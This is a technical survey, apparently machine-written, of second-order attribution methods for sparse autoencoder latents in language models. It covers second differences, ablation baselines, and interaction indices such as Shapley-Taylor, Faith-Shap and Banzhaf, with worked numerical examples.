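# Second-order attribution methods applied to internal features of neural networks

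## Additive and joint effects of features inside a network

Attribution methods measure how much features of a neural network's input or internal state contributed to an output. First-order methods score features one at a time. Second-order methods score pairs of features by how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers developed second-order methods for input features such as words and pixels, and now apply them to features inside the network, especially those that sparse autoencoders find.

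### Activations and dictionary latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. Individual entries of these vectors rarely have a meaning a person can state, so researchers look for units that are easier to interpret.

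A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation x becomes

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each item is a dictionary latent, or latent. Latent i has a fixed direction vᵢ and a value fᵢ(x), which is zero for most latents on any given input. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The SAE's decoder turns latent values back into an activation using only multiplication and addition. A crosscoder works the same way, except that its single set of latents reconstructs activations at several layers at once.

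The error term is not always small. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Even a much smaller error term can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

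### Scoring one feature at a time

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are latents, a coalition is the set of latents kept in one run of the model, and a value function v gives each coalition a number, usually the model's output after the removal of all the other latents. Put the players in a random order, add them one by one, and note how much v changes when player i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all orderings. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, write it for n players as

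φᵢ = Σ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! × (v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A))

where the sum runs over every coalition A that lacks i. The n values add up to the output with all players minus the output with none. An exact computation needs all 2ⁿ coalitions.

Integrated Gradients replaces this on-off switching with a gradual change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, which holds the value each feature takes when it counts as absent (a black image, say). They move in a straight line to the actual input x and accumulate the gradient of the output F on the way:

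IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores also add up to the total change in output, whereas scores based only on the gradient at the input may not. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, but integrating the gradient from x = 0 to x = 2 gives 1, which is the total change in output.

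Activation patching intervenes on the network directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every activation of interest shows which ones carry information about the landmark. If the Colosseum prompt is the "clean" one, this procedure is called noising, and it looks for patches that break the clean behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, patching clean activations into the other run to find which ones restore the clean behaviour. With only one prompt, experimenters can set the activation to zero instead.

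Attribution patching estimates the same effect without a separate run for each component. It multiplies the gradient of the output, taken at the clean activation, by the difference between the patched and clean activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most latents, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. For their experiments, they used a version of Integrated Gradients that takes gradients at ten points on the line between the two activations.

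*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods of this kind for input features and concludes that all of them rest on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline or path. Some of these choices don't affect the scores when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per latent. In that case the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and patching in either direction all give a latent the same score, provided they share a baseline. The scores can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ and the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

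### The second difference

To measure the interaction directly, hold all other latents in some fixed state S and run the model four times: with latents i and j both present, with each alone, and with neither. The second difference is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between features i and j is the change in output from adding j when i is present, minus the change from adding j when i is absent. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes this difference as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative. It is zero when the two features do not interact.

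Whether two latents interact can depend on which other latents are present. Suppose an output is 1 when three particular latents are all present and 0 otherwise. The second difference for any two of them is then 0 if the third is absent and 1 if it is present. An interaction index combines such cases into one score per pair, and indices differ in how they weight the cases.

When latent values vary continuously, the counterpart of the second difference is the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ with respect to two latent values zᵢ and zⱼ. It measures how the slope of the output in one latent changes as the other increases. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and Integrated Hessians, a second-order extension of Integrated Gradients, uses it. For a smooth output, integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle from "absent" to "present" in both latents gives exactly the second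 difference.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a vector form of this relation for a patched component and the signals that bypass it. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes in the residual stream, the interaction equals δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram that the changes span. The same formula applies to two latents if each change is the latent's value times its direction. An interaction can therefore be small because the changes are short or because the output is nearly linear between the four runs.

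"Second-order" here refers to pairs of features or second derivatives, not to the indirect effect a component has by changing what a later component does. An ordinary patch of one latent already captures that indirect effect, because every later layer recomputes its output after the patch.

### Three worked examples

Take two latents, A and B, and three possible outputs. All three rise from 0 with neither latent to 1 with both.

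| Output | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the additive output, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. The pairwise values in the last column distinguish the three outputs, which have identical Shapley values. Integrated Gradients also gives each latent 0.5 in every row when AND is written as AB and OR as A + B − AB, while the mixed second derivatives of AND and OR are +1 and −1, respectively.

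Patching can distinguish the three cases only if it is done in both directions. Under AND, removing either latent from the full pair lowers the output by 1, while adding either one to the empty state has no effect. Under OR, removing either latent has no effect, while adding either one raises the output by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise noising to find the parts of an AND circuit and denoising to find those of an OR circuit. For either latent, the effect of removing it minus the effect of adding it equals the second difference, which is 1 under AND and -1 under OR.

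A positive score indicates synergy, where the latents' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score indicates redundancy, where it is smaller. Pelegrina and colleagues likewise interpret the signs as complementary and redundant effects. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of an AND, in which one attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that needs both words promotes "Prize". Their example of an OR comes from real models, where some attention heads act as backups that take over when experimenters disable the head that normally does the job. The backup usually restores only part of the lost effect, about 0.7 of it in one study, so the interaction is negative but weaker than in a perfect OR.

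These readings assume that both latents push the output up. Suppose each one alone lowers the output from 0 to −1, and the two together also lower it to −1. They are as redundant as the OR pair, yet the second difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. Measuring "are minus is" instead of "is minus are" also flips every sign. A negative score can also mean cancellation. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) discusses the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one feature is on. Its second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, because the second feature cancels the first one's effect rather than repeating it as in an OR. The sign is therefore safe to interpret only alongside the single effects.

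### Why a linear decoder does not make effects additive

An SAE represents the activation as a sum of latent contributions, so removing latent i subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the activation regardless of which other latents are active. The latents' effects on the output need not add up in the same way, because the layers after that point are nonlinear.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) keep or remove the contributions of chosen latents, leave the rest of the activation (including the SAE's error) untouched, and run the remaining layers. If those layers computed a constant plus a weighted sum of the activation's entries, the output would be a constant plus one term per latent, and every second difference would be zero. Any interaction they measure therefore comes from nonlinearity in the remaining layers.

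A single neuron can produce a joint effect. Suppose A and B each add 1 to a neuron's input when present. Across the four runs (neither feature, only A, only B, both), a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is OR. This is the same function on which the plain gradient failed earlier, with x = A + B. The dictionary does not distinguish these cases, because A and B could have the same values and directions in both. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) treats this as a general limit of dictionary methods, which explain activations through independent features and so incur an error wherever a nonlinear layer makes those features interact.

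The derivative version of the measure can also miss interactions in ReLU neurons. Each neuron's function is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks, as Janizek and colleagues point out for ReLU networks generally. The second difference detects the interaction because its four runs fall on both sides of a kink.

### When single-latent scores predict joint effects

Explanations and interventions usually involve several latents, but the scores that select them often come from one latent at a time. Marks and colleagues, for example, estimate each latent's effect separately and keep those above a threshold. In practice, then, the question is when single-latent scores predict what several latents do together. For a pair, with Δ as the second difference, the answer is short:

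gain from adding both = gain from A alone + gain from B alone + Δ

loss from removing both = loss from removing A + loss from removing B − Δ

If the output is the AND of two active latents, removing either one lowers it by 1. Adding these effects gives 2, but removing both latents lowers the output by only 1. If the output is the OR of the two, removing either one has no effect, while removing both lowers it by 1. A threshold on individual removal effects would discard both latents, although the output depends on having at least one of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching several components equals the sum of their individual effects plus a term for every subset of two or more. Ten components have 1,013 such subsets. Adding individual effects is accurate when these terms are small or cancel out, but the individual effects alone are not enough to determine whether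 they do.

Delisle and Tan describe a case where a latent's individual score depends heavily on the other latents. In several models one direction dominates the activations, and an SAE may reconstruct it from dozens of latents that each point partly in other directions. Those other components cancel when all the latents in the group are present. Removing one latent appears to break the cancellation, and the resulting damage places that latent near the top of the importance ranking. In GPT-2, removing a single latent can raise perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17%. Yet on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. A high score here mostly reflects how one training run happened to divide the dominant direction among latents.

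Other methods assume additivity. *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for finding redundant features, relies on a condition called null monotonicity, which says that a feature that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger set containing that small set. The paper argues that the condition is natural for SAE latents because they behave approximately additively, but it lists leftover interactions as one way the condition could fail. The AND pair violates this condition, since A adds nothing to the empty set but produces the full effect when added to B. Ma and colleagues found some departure from additivity in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though in many it was small.

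## Setting up the measurement: which latents, how to remove them, which output to read

Before measuring a second difference, an experimenter must choose which latents to treat as players, how to remove one, what value to replace it with and which output to record. The interaction score for the same two latents can be zero under one set of choices and nonzero under another.

### Which latents are the players

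A simple rule is to take the latents that are most active on the prompt. Ma and colleagues use the 16 with the largest values at one token position. This avoids including latents whose value is already zero. Removing such a latent has no effect, so its second difference with any partner is zero. But the selected latents change with the prompt, and a pair has a score only where both are selected. When Ma and colleagues raised the cut-off from 6 to 20 latents in Gemma-3 1B, the share of output variation that single-latent effects left unexplained rose from 4.6% to 8.7% on a number-comparison task. They treat each cut-off as giving a separate explanation, not a better estimate of the same quantity.

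The latents that contribute most to an activation do not always matter most to the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one latent raises that probability to 0.353. Removing another changes the activations only a quarter as much but raises the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their main results.

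Experimenters can instead rank latents by a gradient estimate of their effect. Guo and colleagues used this ranking to choose sets of up to ten latents. Removing these sets on new prompts shifted the answer's log-probability by 0.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the model. Removing latents chosen by regression coefficients fitted to natural prompts shifted it by less than 0.03. A gradient ranking still scores latents one at a time, so it can drop both members of an OR pair.

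Using a fixed list of latents makes scores comparable across prompts. Ma and colleagues, for a steering experiment that added latent directions to the activations, used 16 latents whose activity had correlated with correct answers on a question benchmark in earlier work. A fixed list omits latents that matter only on particular prompts, and there may be many of these. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took the top-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share of them recurred on at least half of the prompts. The median was 78–89% for attention heads and MLP blocks, depending on the scoring method, and about 4% for single MLP neurons. Their evidence on dictionary features is only preliminary, but latents are closer to neurons than to whole blocks in how finely they divide the model.

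An SAE reads one token position at a time, so a latent that fires at three positions has three nonzero values. Removing all three together treats the latent as one player and gives it a single score, which hides any interaction between positions. Treating each position separately reveals those interactions but requires many more measurements. 16 latents at one position form 120 pairs, while 16 latents at each of ten positions form 12,720. Measuring only the last position takes less computation but misses many effects. Guo and colleagues found 548 combinations of latent and task in which removing the latent had a non-negligible estimated effect, and in 213 of them the latent never fired at the last position. A crosscoder latent also contributes to several layers, so the experimenter must specify which layers to remove it from.

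### Subtracting a latent or rebuilding the activation

Ma and colleagues remove latents by subtraction. If N is the set of players and S is the coalition to keep, the edited activation is

x(S) = x − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ

where the sum runs over the players in N that are not in S. Everything else stays in place: the constant b, the error ε(x) and all latents outside N. With every player kept, the activation is exactly the original one, so v(N) is the output of the unmodified model. The values fᵢ(x) come from the original run, and the experimenter does not run the encoder again on the edited activation. Guo and colleagues, who use the same kind of edit, point out that the encoder then affects only the size of the edit. Its thresholds do not disturb the gradient of the output.

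The alternative is to rebuild the activation from the kept latents alone:

x′(S) = b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ

where the sum now runs over the latents in S. This discards the error and, when N is a short list, every latent outside it. With every player kept, v(N) is the output of the model running on a reconstruction, which can be much worse than the original. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports this cost for a small story-writing model, on a scale where 1 is the model's original loss and 0 is the loss with all the layer's latents removed. The crosscoder study kept every latent and still saw the score fall from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

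Two latents contribute the same vectors under either rule, but those vectors are added to a different baseline activation, which can create an interaction or hide one. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B + E − 1), where A and B are each 1 when their latent is present and the SAE's error contributes E = 1. With subtraction, the four runs (neither latent, only A, only B, both) give 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the second difference is 0. Rebuilding sets E to 0, so the runs give 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the second difference is +1. The neuron computes an AND of A and B on the reconstruction, but not on the real activation.

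Rebuilding is the right way to measure how much of a behaviour the dictionary can account for by itself. Subtraction is better for studying how latents combine in the actual model. An experimenter who suspects that the error matters can also treat it as a player and measure its interactions with the latents.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual baselines

Subtracting a latent's whole contribution from the activation sets the latent to zero. More generally, replacing fᵢ(x) with a reference value rᵢ adds (rᵢ − fᵢ(x))vᵢ to the activation. Mean ablation sets rᵢ to the latent's average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual baseline sets rᵢ to the latent's value on a matched prompt, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one.

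Latents are often zero, but a latent may almost never equal its mean. For example, a latent that equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1. Mean ablation also changes latents that are inactive on the prompt, which adds a trace of features the prompt lacks. A counterfactual baseline narrows the question to what differs between two prompts, since a latent with the same value on both is left unchanged. The players should then include latents that are active on either prompt, because a list drawn from the plural prompt alone would miss any latent that fires only for singular subjects.

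Li and Subramani repeated their ablations of heads, MLP blocks and neurons with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. Pair scores are probably more sensitive to the baseline, because the interaction formula δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂ includes both edits as factors. If the curvature H̄ stays the same, a baseline that makes both edits half as long halves each latent's first-order effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter.

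### Activations the model never produces

Removing latents can produce activations that never occur on real text, and the network's response to these may have little to do with how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric argument. Suppose a pair of activation coordinates always stays within a distance r of some centre. Measured from that centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both possible, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 away and so outside the natural range. A second difference with a counterfactual baseline creates such mixtures. The runs that change only one latent may resemble no real prompt, even if the runs that change both or neither do. In their experiments, SAE reconstructions and two kinds of patching all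 moved activations away from the natural distribution.

The departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could tell the difference. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so none of the prompts activated it. Some patches produced the expected answer only because they triggered a planted unit. Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor indicator of these patches, and it did worse than chance on a pronoun task in all four models. Checking that edited activations stay close to natural ones is therefore not enough to validate a baseline. This problem can affect pair scores,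 because a unit that fires only when two edits combine produces a second difference that would never appear on natural prompts.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of such reliance in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained patches to succeed while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their natural range. These experiments patched whole activations or single directions, so the rate for removing SAE latents is unknown.

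### How far first-order estimates hold

Gradients describe how the output responds close to the current activation, and removing a latent can be a long step away from it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching for a change δ in the activation as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian at the starting activation. For a smooth output, the remainder grows no faster than the cube of the length of δ. Doubling the change thus doubles the estimate but quadruples the first error term. They measured the error on the five most influential components, as a share of the range of true effects, and got between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. On one of these the changes were so large that adding the quadratic term raised the error from 22% to 47%. Most of these tests used attention heads and neurons.

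Guo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether the scores used to discover latents predict the effects of intervening on them. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each, on tasks such as naming a country's language or completing a sum. Discovery scores, such as correlations, are computed from natural prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that these scores cannot in general determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies on those prompts. For example, suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal on the prompts, and the output equals the second coordinate. A regression of the output on the first coordinate predicts that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing it alone has no effect.

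For latents with the largest regression coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering. Gradient estimates were almost exact for small steps, with a median ratio of measured to estimated effect of 1.00.

Guo and colleagues then took larger steps, scaled to the highest value each latent reached on the test prompts. They counted an estimate as failed if the measured effect differed from it by more than 50%. When the step equaled the maximum, estimates failed for 4–24% of combinations of latent and task, depending on the model and how they had selected the latents. At five times the maximum, the share rose to 65–74% for latents selected by a feature-importance test and 39–60% for those selected by regression coefficient.

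These figures make the gradient look more accurate than it is for predicting the effect of removing a latent. The measured effect compares a step forwards with an equal step backwards, which cancels the quadratic part of the response. Removing a latent is a step in only one direction, so the quadratic part remains. Even so, the gradient gave the right sign for 91–97% of the single-latent removals that had any effect.

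Adding up estimates for several latents is less reliable. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed estimates for ten latents predicted that removing them would raise the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.18 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.14. When Guo and colleagues scaled down such joint removals, the error shrank roughly with the square of the edit's size in all four models, as a quadratic term would. At full removal, interactions between latents made up more than half of the error only in Gemma-2-9B. An inaccurate sum of gradient estimates is therefore not enough to show that latents interact, because each latent's own effect can also be nonlinear.

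Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about edit size without using gradients. They split the output's variation across coalitions into parts due to single latents, pairs and larger groups, much as a Fourier series splits a signal into frequencies. When they removed only half of each latent's contribution, the share due to pairs and larger groups fell in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour. Reports of a pair score should therefore state the size of the edit used to measure it.

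### Which output to read

When the behaviour is a choice between two words, a common output is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right word minus its raw score for the wrong one. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the measurement reflects only the choice between the two words. But if removing a latent makes some third word the most likely continuation, the logit difference may not change at all. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole answer, which does change when competing words become more likely and can handle answers of several tokens. However, converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so it can make additive effects look like interactions.

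The loss over a body of text suits questions about a whole layer or dictionary. It shows that performance changed, but not which behaviour changed. Because a lower loss is better, its signs are the opposite of those for a logit difference. Accuracy works only across many prompts, since on a single prompt it is either 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues averaged it over 1,400 questions in their steering experiment.

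An experimenter can also read a value inside the network, such as a later latent or a single neuron. This helps to locate an interaction, because any interaction measured there must arise between the edit and that unit. It does not show that the interaction matters for behaviour, since effects in different units can cancel before they reach the output. A later latent also has a threshold, so two contributions that simply add in its input can produce an AND, where the latent activates only if both are present.

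### A complete setup for one prompt

Liu and Chen use the prompt "The keys near the cabinet", which should continue with "are" because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. Applying the method of Ma and colleagues to it gives this setup:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model and site | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22, last token ("cabinet") |
| Players N | The 16 latents with the largest values at that site |
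| Removal | x(S) = x − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ over the players not in S |
| Baseline | Zero, with each contribution removed in full |
| Held fixed | The SAE's error, the constant and all latents outside N |
| Output v(S) | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" after the last token |

This example uses invented numbers for two of the players, A and B, with the other 14 kept present. The logit difference is 3.0 with both latents, 2.0 with A alone, 2.2 with B alone and 0.6 with neither, so the second difference is 3.0 − 2.0 − 2.2 + 0.6 = −0.6. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and removing B lowers it by 1.0, but removing both lowers it by 2.4, which is 0.6 more than the sum of the separate drops. Both latents favour "are", and each partly makes up for the loss of the other.

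This score measures only what the two latents contribute at "cabinet". In earlier layers, information about the plural subject may still be at "keys", so Liu and Chen intervene on the subject token in those layers and on the last token only at a later layer. To compare with a singular subject instead of zero, the experimenter would run "The key near the cabinet", record each latent's value at the same site, and add the difference between the two values times vᵢ.

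It also covers only one of the 16,384 combinations in which the other 14 latents can be present or absent. Each combination has its own second difference for A and B.

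## Scoring pairs by switching latents on and off

An interaction index for two latents averages their second differences over all combinations of the other latents. The −0.6 for A and B with the other 14 present is one such second difference. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace the idea to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who averaged over coalitions of the other players in a game and called the result a "co-value". Game theorists have since proposed several ways to weight the average, and the choice can change the size and even the sign of an interaction. Below, a pair's context is the set of other latents present during the measurement.

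### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend, also known as the Möbius coefficient, is a number for every set of latents, not only for pairs. For a set T it is

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, including T itself and the empty set. For a single latent this is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of adding the latent to the empty state. For a pair it is the second difference in the empty context. For three latents it is

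a({i, j, k}) = v({i, j, k}) − v({i, j}) − v({i, k}) − v({j, k}) + v({i}) + v({j}) + v({k}) − v(∅)

which is the part of their joint output that no smaller set among them accounts for. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of a coalition S gives back v(S) exactly.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses dividends to explain how networks respond to masked inputs. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly contribute the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that contribution. The paper proves that the dividends reproduce the network's output under all 2ⁿ ways of masking n words. This is true of any function, so it is not evidence that the network works by detecting such sets of words. The paper's experiments are more informative, as they found that most dividends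 were close to zero and that 10 to 100 of them were enough to approximate the output of most networks tested.

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that the dividends of large sets were usually near zero in three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B). They also proved that only a few dividends can be large if three conditions hold: sets above some size have no dividend, the network becomes more confident on average as more of the input is visible, and its confidence does not collapse on masked inputs.

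The players in these studies were parts of the input, such as words and image regions, so the sparsity may not carry over to latents. Sparsity also depends on how the output combines the players. Each dividend describes an AND, and representing an OR takes many dividends. For example, an output that is 1 when at least one of ten backup latents is present has 1,023 nonzero dividends, each +1 or −1. Sparsity also depends on the baseline, and the 2021 paper includes a procedure that adjusts the baseline to make the dividends sparser.

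Dividends also explain why second differences vary with context. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, show that

Δᵢⱼ(S) = Σ a(L ∪ {i, j})

where the sum runs over every subset L of the context S. In the empty context, only the pair's own dividend remains. With every other latent present, the second difference is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both i and j. The −0.6 for A and B therefore combines 16,384 dividends. It does not reveal whether A and B interact by themselves or only as members of larger groups.

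### Four ways to average over contexts

The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one fused player. Put this player and the other latents in a random order, and take the second difference in the context of the latents that come before the fused player. The index is the average over all orders:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × Δᵢⱼ(S)

Every context size, from no other latents to all n − 2 of them, receives the same total weight.

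The Shapley-Taylor index keeps i and j separate and uses the latents that come before both of them. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the formula

Iᵢⱼ = (2/n) Σ Δᵢⱼ(S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Both i and j have to come after the whole context, which happens more often when the context is small, so small contexts get more weight. The index also gives each single latent a score, v({i}) − v(∅).

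Faith-Shap starts from prediction instead of random orders. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for scores for single latents and pairs that add up, within each coalition S, to something as close as possible to v(S). They minimise the squared error, giving coalition S the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

and they require an exact match for the empty and full coalitions. With single scores only, this fit produces the ordinary Shapley value. When pairs are included, each pair's score is again an average of second differences, with the most weight on contexts of middling size.

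The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻², as if a coin flip decided whether each other latent is present. Since most combinations of 14 latents contain about half of them, contexts with 5 to 9 latents receive 82% of the weight. Here is how the indices distribute their weight for a pair among 16 latents:

| Index | None of the other 14 present | Exactly 7 present | All 14 present |
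|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Shapley interaction | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Faith-Shap | 2.2% | 9.4% | 2.2% |
| Banzhaf | 0.006% | 20.9% | 0.006% |

These differences can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues give an example in which 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Once two are present, the payoff is one unit per person minus 0.1 for every pair. The second difference for any two people is therefore −0.1 whenever at least two others are present. Because of the two-person minimum, it is 1.9 when nobody else is present and −1.1 when one other person is. The Banzhaf score for a pair is −0.113 and the Faith-Shap score is −0.091, both close to the −0.1 that holds in most contexts. The Shapley interaction index is 0 and the Shapley-Taylor score is +0.1.

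With latents, the smallest contexts are the least natural because they remove the most from the activation. The dividend of a pair uses only the empty context, and Shapley-Taylor gives small contexts more weight than the other averages do.

### Three latents that must all be present

In the earlier example, the output is 1 only when latents A, B and C are all present. The second difference for A and B is therefore 1 with C and 0 without it. An index that averages over contexts gives the pair a score equal to the total weight it puts on contexts where C is present.

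The dividend of the pair is 0 because it uses only the empty context. The dividend of all three latents is 1, which accounts for the whole interaction. The Shapley interaction index treats A and B as a single player, and C comes before that player in half of all orders, so the score is 1/2. For Shapley-Taylor, C has to come before both A and B, which happens in a third of all orders, so the score is 1/3. The Banzhaf index weights the two contexts equally and gives 1/2.

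Faith-Shap gives each latent a score s and each pair a score q. The prediction for the full coalition must match the true output exactly, so 3s + 3q = 1 and q = 1/3 − s. The predicted output is then s for a coalition of one latent and 2s + q = s + 1/3 for a coalition of two, while the true output is 0 in both cases. With three latents, the fit weights all six of these coalitions equally, so it minimises s² + (s + 1/3)², which gives s = −1/6 and q = 1/2. Each latent has a negative score even though none ever lowers the output, because the negative scores offset pair scores that would otherwise make the predictions for coalitions of two too high.

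A Fourier coefficient measures the same interaction on another scale. Suppose an experimenter keeps each latent independently with probability p. Marichal and Mathonet replace each on-off variable xᵢ, which is 1 if latent i is present and 0 if not, with

(xᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying these variables together over a set of latents gives one function per set, and functions for different sets are uncorrelated. The Fourier coefficient of a set is the average, over random coalitions, of the output times that set's function. At p = 1/2 the new variables are simply +1 for present and −1 for absent. In the example, the output is 1 in only one of the eight coalitions, where every variable is +1, so the coefficient of each pair is 1/8. That is a quarter of the Banzhaf score. In general, a pair's coefficient is p(1 − p) times a version of the Banzhaf index that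 includes each other latent with probability p.

The table collects the scores. The last column extends the example to an output that needs t latents, where t is at least 3.

| Index | Each single latent | Each pair | Sum of singles and pairs | Each pair if t latents are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 6/(t(t + 1)) |
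| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/(t − 1) |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | 1/2ᵗ⁻² |
| Fourier, p = 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/2ᵗ |

If the output needs ten latents to be on together, each pair of them scores 0.111 on the Shapley interaction index, 0.055 on Faith-Shap, 0.022 on Shapley-Taylor and 0.004 on the Banzhaf index. Joint effects among many latents therefore barely change Banzhaf scores but can noticeably change the others.

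The squares of the Fourier coefficients add up to the variance of the output across coalitions, so they also show how much of that variance comes from sets of each size. In the three-latent example, the three singles, three pairs and one triple all have a coefficient of 1/8. Single latents therefore account for 3/7 of the variance, pairs for another 3/7 and the triple for 1/7. The output looks 43% additive by this kind of measure, which Ma and colleagues use, even though it requires all three latents.

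### Why all the indices use the same dividends

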